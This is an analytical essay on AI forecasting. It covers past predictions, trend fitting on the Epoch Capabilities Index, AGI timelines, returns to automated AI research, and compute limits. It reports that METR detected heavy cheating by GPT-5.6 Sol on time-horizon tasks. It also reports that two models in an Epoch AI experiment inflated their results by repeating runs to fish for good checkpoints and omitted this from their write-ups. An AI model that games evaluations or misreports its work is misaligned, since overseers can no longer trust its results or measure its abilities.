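Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a forecast that is much easier to test. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. He relied mainly on the steady improvement in hardware, but he expected the software to involve many false starts and to arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He also said he might be wrong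 if brains were far more powerful than most people thought. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex chips.

Hardware progress continued, and Vinge's range has four years left. AI can already do some mathematics that the best people had tried and failed to do, but it does not surpass them in every kind of intellectual work, so the forecast remains open. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, and that forecast also remains open.

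A forecast can also come out well even though the hardware trend it assumed was wrong. In 2006 Schmidhuber expected computers to keep getting 1,000 times faster each decade. He predicted that by 2031 fairly general problem-solvers would outperform most people in many commercially important areas. That forecast looks good, but the top speed in the standard supercomputer ranking rose only about 6,000-fold between 2006 and 2025, while his trend implied about 500,000-fold. AI companies partly made up the difference by buying far more chips and using less precise arithmetic, and better training methods also helped.

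### Forecasts of decline

Forecasts that progress was about to stop have a poor record too. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers predicted that chips would stop improving. But research laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. In 1996 there were new warnings that electronics might have only a decade of progress left. Those warnings were partly right, because the speed of a single processor stopped rising quickly around 2005. But manufacturers put more processors on each chip, which suited neural networks.

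In May 2018 the computer vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a blog post called *AI winter is well on its way*. He argued that image recognition was improving little despite huge increases in compute, and that self-driving cars were much further from working than companies claimed. He was right about the cars, which missed their promised dates by years. Growth in the largest training runs also slowed soon afterwards. But no winter followed. Piekniewski had looked for diminishing returns in images and driving, and the next large gains came in text. OpenAI published GPT-1 within weeks of the post, and GPT-3 later achieved far more than earlier language models.

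He had also compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to date. Such a forecast can't be proved wrong, however long the boom lasts. An investor who acted on it in 2018 would have missed at least eight years of growth.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued more specifically that larger networks would remain unreliable and that developers should combine them with symbolic methods. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 within about a year, so deep learning had not reached its limit when he said it had. His recommendation has held up better, since the system behind the Riemann proof paired a neural network with a symbolic checker, though the network supplied most of the new capability.

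Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, doubted that language models could produce text containing new ideas, because they choose each word from patterns in their training data. The results in mathematics have refuted that claim. Haigh also quotes Yann LeCun's view that these models are "not a path toward human-level intelligence". This view has no deadline and could still turn out to be right if another method reaches that level first.

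Haigh also forecast that investors would be disappointed even if the technology lived up to the hype, as they had been with railways in the nineteenth century and internet companies in the 1990s. The fall in AI share prices in the autumn of 2026 is consistent with this forecast.

| Forecast | Deadline | Date | Method or evidence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late | Far more search than they expected | – |
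| Simon and Newell: important theorem | 1967 | 29 or 59 years late | Right about checking, wrong about finding | – |
| Simon: any human work | 1980 | Wrong by decades | Relied on heuristics | Wrong about scientists and managers |
| DARPA: Strategic Computing | 1993 | Missed for most applications | Wrong for expert systems, right for speech | – |
| Moravec: a million-dollar human equivalent | Late 1980s | Too early | Right that AI lacked compute | – |
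| Moravec: $1,000 hardware | 2020s | About right for speed | Right about learning from examples | Wrong about who would pay for large machines |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open | Hardware trend continued | Open |
| Piekniewski: AI winter | None | No winter by 2026 | Generalised from images and driving | Right about delays to self-driving cars |

### The forecasts people remember

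Scoring only famous forecasts is misleading, because spectacular errors are more likely to become famous. Some of the quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. Muehlhauser found other serious errors in the article, which described the Stanford robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

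Less famous experts were more cautious. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. About three-fifths therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early. The largest group gave the only answer that has not been proven wrong, but histories rarely quote them.

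Collections of published forecasts have their own bias. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65, of which 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI researchers, a circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the forecasts dated from between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolations from computing power, and two of them were by Moravec.

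Forecasters can also revise their predictions. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. Recording only the later forecast would make him look more accurate than he was, while omitting it would make him look more stubborn.

One of the better early forecasts came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from such networks for a decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the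 brain. Shannon was right about the method and sensibly cautious about the date, but his forecast is much less famous than Simon's. Muehlhauser suspects that many other researchers shared his caution and never published a forecast because they had nothing exciting to predict.

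## What can be said about the next phase?

Most forecasts about the next phase of AI make one of three claims. Some people predict that a measured trend will continue, for example that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will keep rising by about 15 points a year. Some predict that a capability, such as AGI, will arrive by a certain date. Others predict that something new will take over as the main source of progress, as computing power supposedly did in 2012.

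Of three kinds of forecast, extending a trend is the easiest to support. It requires past measurements and an assumption about the shape of the curve. Putting a date on a capability is harder, because the forecaster also has to know which score corresponds to that capability. Predicting a new driver is the hardest, because the forecaster has to judge how much something will matter before it has had much effect on the measurements. In early 2024, for example, no trend in benchmark scores pointed to reasoning models.

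### One trend, two curves

Even extending a trend can be very uncertain. In its study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted several curves to the ECI, including a straight line,

y = a + bt,

and a hyperbola,

y = a + b / (t₀ − t).

Here y is the score and t is time in years. The line rises by b points every year. On the hyperbola, t₀ − t shrinks as time passes, so the score rises faster and faster and becomes infinite at the date t₀.

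A straight line and a hyperbola both fit the recent records well. The table uses nine records that reasoning models set between September 2024, when o1-mini scored 137, and November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The best-fitting line rises by 15.5 points a year, and the best-fitting hyperbola becomes infinite around September 2030.

| Curve | Typical error | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
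|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.8 points | 171 | 186 | 202 |
| Hyperbola | 1.2 points | 173 | 206 | 274 |

The curves are only two points apart now, but they will be 20 points apart in a year and more than 70 in two years. The hyperbola's smaller error is weak evidence for it, because a hyperbola with a very distant t₀ is almost a straight line, so a hyperbola can always fit about as well as a line.

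The date in 2030 isn't reliable either. Hyperbolas that become infinite in 2029 or 2031 fit almost as well. The seven records up to June 2026 don't curve upwards at all, so a hyperbola fitted that month would have given no date. The upturn comes from the two records since then, GPT-6 Astra's and Fable 5.2's. Epoch AI also switched the index to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The scores used here for those two models date from after the switch, so the switch may account for part of the upturn.

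Experienced forecasters also struggle with short trends. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, as well as members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question concerned a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time rather than 50%. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

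The experts' longer forecast is harder to understand. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, but the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown.

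### From a trend to a date

Time horizons should be easier to connect to a capability than index points because they are measured in hours of human work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, listed METR's time horizons, which rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled roughly ten and a half times in four years, or about once every 4.6 months.

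The measurement became unreliable in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that METR had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. METR normally treats cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. The choice between counting cheating as failure and counting it as success therefore changed the result by about 4.6 doublings, or about 21 months of progress at the average rate. METR considered none of the figures robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

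Predicted dates for AGI depend on definitions as well as measurements. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Legg thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2028. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. His definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

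Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute had the most detailed definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

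| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI does what people can typically do | More likely than not before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | 20% chance before 2029 |
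| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The experts' date of 2050 is a forecast of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. That implies a chance of only about 40% by 2050, rising to 50% some time in the late 2050s.

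Definitions explain a lot of the spread. The same experts gave 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, and that twenty-year difference comes entirely from what they were asked to predict. But Patel's date for every field is twenty years earlier than the experts' date for AGI, and definitions can't explain that gap because Patel's standard of ability is higher. The limit on cost and the wait for the panel to agree might add a few years to the experts' date. The experts also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have changed some minds. The rest is probably real disagreement about the speed of progress. The date is also very uncertain under a single definition, since the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

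The effect of a stricter definition of AGI also depends on how fast the forecaster expects progress to be. If the stricter definition requires 31 more points on the ECI, the linear trend takes two years from November 2027 to rise that far, while the hyperbolic trend takes about seven months. The choice of definition therefore changes the forecast date less for people who expect progress to accelerate.

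### If AI does the research

The most discussed candidate for a new driver is AI that does AI research. People hope or fear that this will create a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI.

In the February 2026 reassessment for Epoch AI, Anson Ho described the number on which most models of this loop depend, the returns to research, r. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r, the returns are r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and better efficiency lets those chips run proportionally more AI researchers. If the first doubling of total research takes a year, the next one needs twice as much work, but the researchers do it 2^r times as fast. It therefore takes

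2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r) years.

- With r = 2, the doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. All of them together take less than two years.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes a year.
- With r = 0.5, they take one year, 1.4 years, 2 years and so on.

Progress speeds up further progress if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. With r = 2, total research follows a hyperbola like the one fitted to the ECI. Nothing physical can become infinite, as this curve does, so the model must stop applying at some point.

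Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that these estimates were too low because they assumed efficiency improves only threefold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, which would roughly double r, since log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1.

However, the estimates may also credit research with gains that came from compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the methods developed by 2023 were worth a factor of about 20 in training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but 3,360 in runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If training runs had stayed small, the same research would have produced only

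log 20 / log 3,360 ≈ 37%

of the gain on a log scale. An apparent r of 2 would then be about 0.74 with compute held fixed, and only an apparent r above 2.7 would be enough for progress to keep accelerating.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 2.7, which is extrapolated from tiny experiments. Automated researchers would also start with far larger computers than the ones that ran 10¹⁶ FLOP. They could look for methods that work best on the chips they already have, or improve the training data, which may depend less on scale. But they would still need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

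Ho became more doubtful that a software explosion would happen, but did not rule it out. He gave about a 15% chance to the extreme case in which automating AI research makes training 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

Even before AI research is automated, speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It put the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight, while Anthropic's estimate implied about forty. The same self-reported productivity gain can therefore imply very different rates of progress, depending on which estimate is used.

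### Can AI do a research project alone?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) described an experiment that tested this. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this method or had internet access.

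On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training, and correcting for that lowers the figure to 15%. In the full report by Owen (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is no useful improvement. Sol's small success seems to have come from combining existing methods.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Somebody would have to check all of this work before using it, which reduces the time that automation saves.

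Newer models did better but had probably been exposed to the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, though its output did not mention this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Exposure to the idea was evidently not enough, so both having ideas and carrying out the research are still obstacles.

A study of two unpublished conference papers found something similar. Agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasted this with agents' progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Neither study gives a reliable success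 rate, because one covered only two papers and the other a single method, but they show that AI could not yet be trusted to do a whole project alone.

### What Anthropic's records show

AI can speed up research without working alone, though. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy and comes from Epoch AI, which had rated AI's role in over sixty research tasks. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

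Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of this work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

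The jump may overstate the underlying change, because a task counts only once it is rated "leads". If most tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could move many of them above it. It also matters that a company's own models graded their role in its work.

Even if the 26% is right, it doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. If Claude finished that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

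1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

At 90%, the factor would be ten, so the last few tasks that people still do matter more and more. This calculation leaves out the speedup Claude gives to tasks it doesn't lead and the time people spend supervising the tasks it does.

METR, an outside group, has tried to measure the actual speed-up. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

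The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) noted that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

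METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled, AI use alone would have raised it by 80%, and other changes by 20%. In informal votes, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these votes very weak evidence, but they don't contradict its estimate. A twelvefold speed-up of researchers would make progress 2.9 times as fast by Redwood's conversion, and 1.6 times by Anthropic's.

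Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

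The test of lone researchers and the assessment of Anthropic are compatible, because employees told METR that AI mainly helps people and doesn't yet contribute much on its own. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

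Whether the speedup compounds depends on r, and a single doubling of the pace isn't enough to determine r, because progress speeds up when AI first adds to the research effort, whatever r is. If r is below 1, the benefit then fades. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the work and it wasn't confident. Anthropic's compute also grew throughout, even if no faster than before. If the pace kept increasing while compute stayed constant, that would be a clear sign that r exceeds 1, but no leading company is likely to choose to hold its compute constant.

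A forecast that treats a new driver as an ordinary trend can easily hide this problem. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are like the ones Claude already leads, but the experiments on complete projects suggest that they may be harder.

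### Chips, power and money

If progress continues to need more compute, chips could become a limit within a few years. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that the five developers with the most compute had half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If they started from that share and increased their compute fourfold a year while the world's supply grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it by about the middle of 2027. With threefold growth, they could continue until late 2030.

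Chip supply can grow quickly when a manufacturer expands. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to two million Nvidia H100s. That is double what it shipped in the previous quarter, and more than all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Demand still exceeds supply, and supply is much tighter in China. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

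Power use can't keep growing at the recent rate for long either. The power drawn by OpenAI's rented data centres roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about 56 gigawatts at the end of 2028, more than a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips could reduce this, but a company also has to find sites, build data centres and connect them to a power supply.

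If Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled each year for two more years, it would rise from an annual rate of nearly $40 billion to about $640 billion. Investors would have to expect very large future revenues to fund this.

These figures suggest that growth in compute will probably slow before 2030, though none of them shows that progress will stop. The likely slowdown makes the dispute over r more important. If AI can find large improvements using existing chips, a shortage of new ones may not matter much, but if most improvements depend on scale, automated researchers will run into the same limits as human ones.

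### Institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work.

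This is largely a forecast about effects, so it could be right even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. It has some historical support, since companies in the 1980s bought expert systems they couldn't maintain. A hospital or a court may take years to change its procedures, however good the software is. The argument is weaker for AI companies, because they can adopt a new model before anyone else and their staff know how to use it. The delay is therefore likely to be shortest in the organisations where a feedback loop would start.

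Governments and companies can also slow AI down on purpose. In June 2026 a US export-control directive temporarily kept Claude Fable 5 out of public use, while OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. METR's staff, who were midway through their assessment at the time, found that Anthropic itself was still speeding up.
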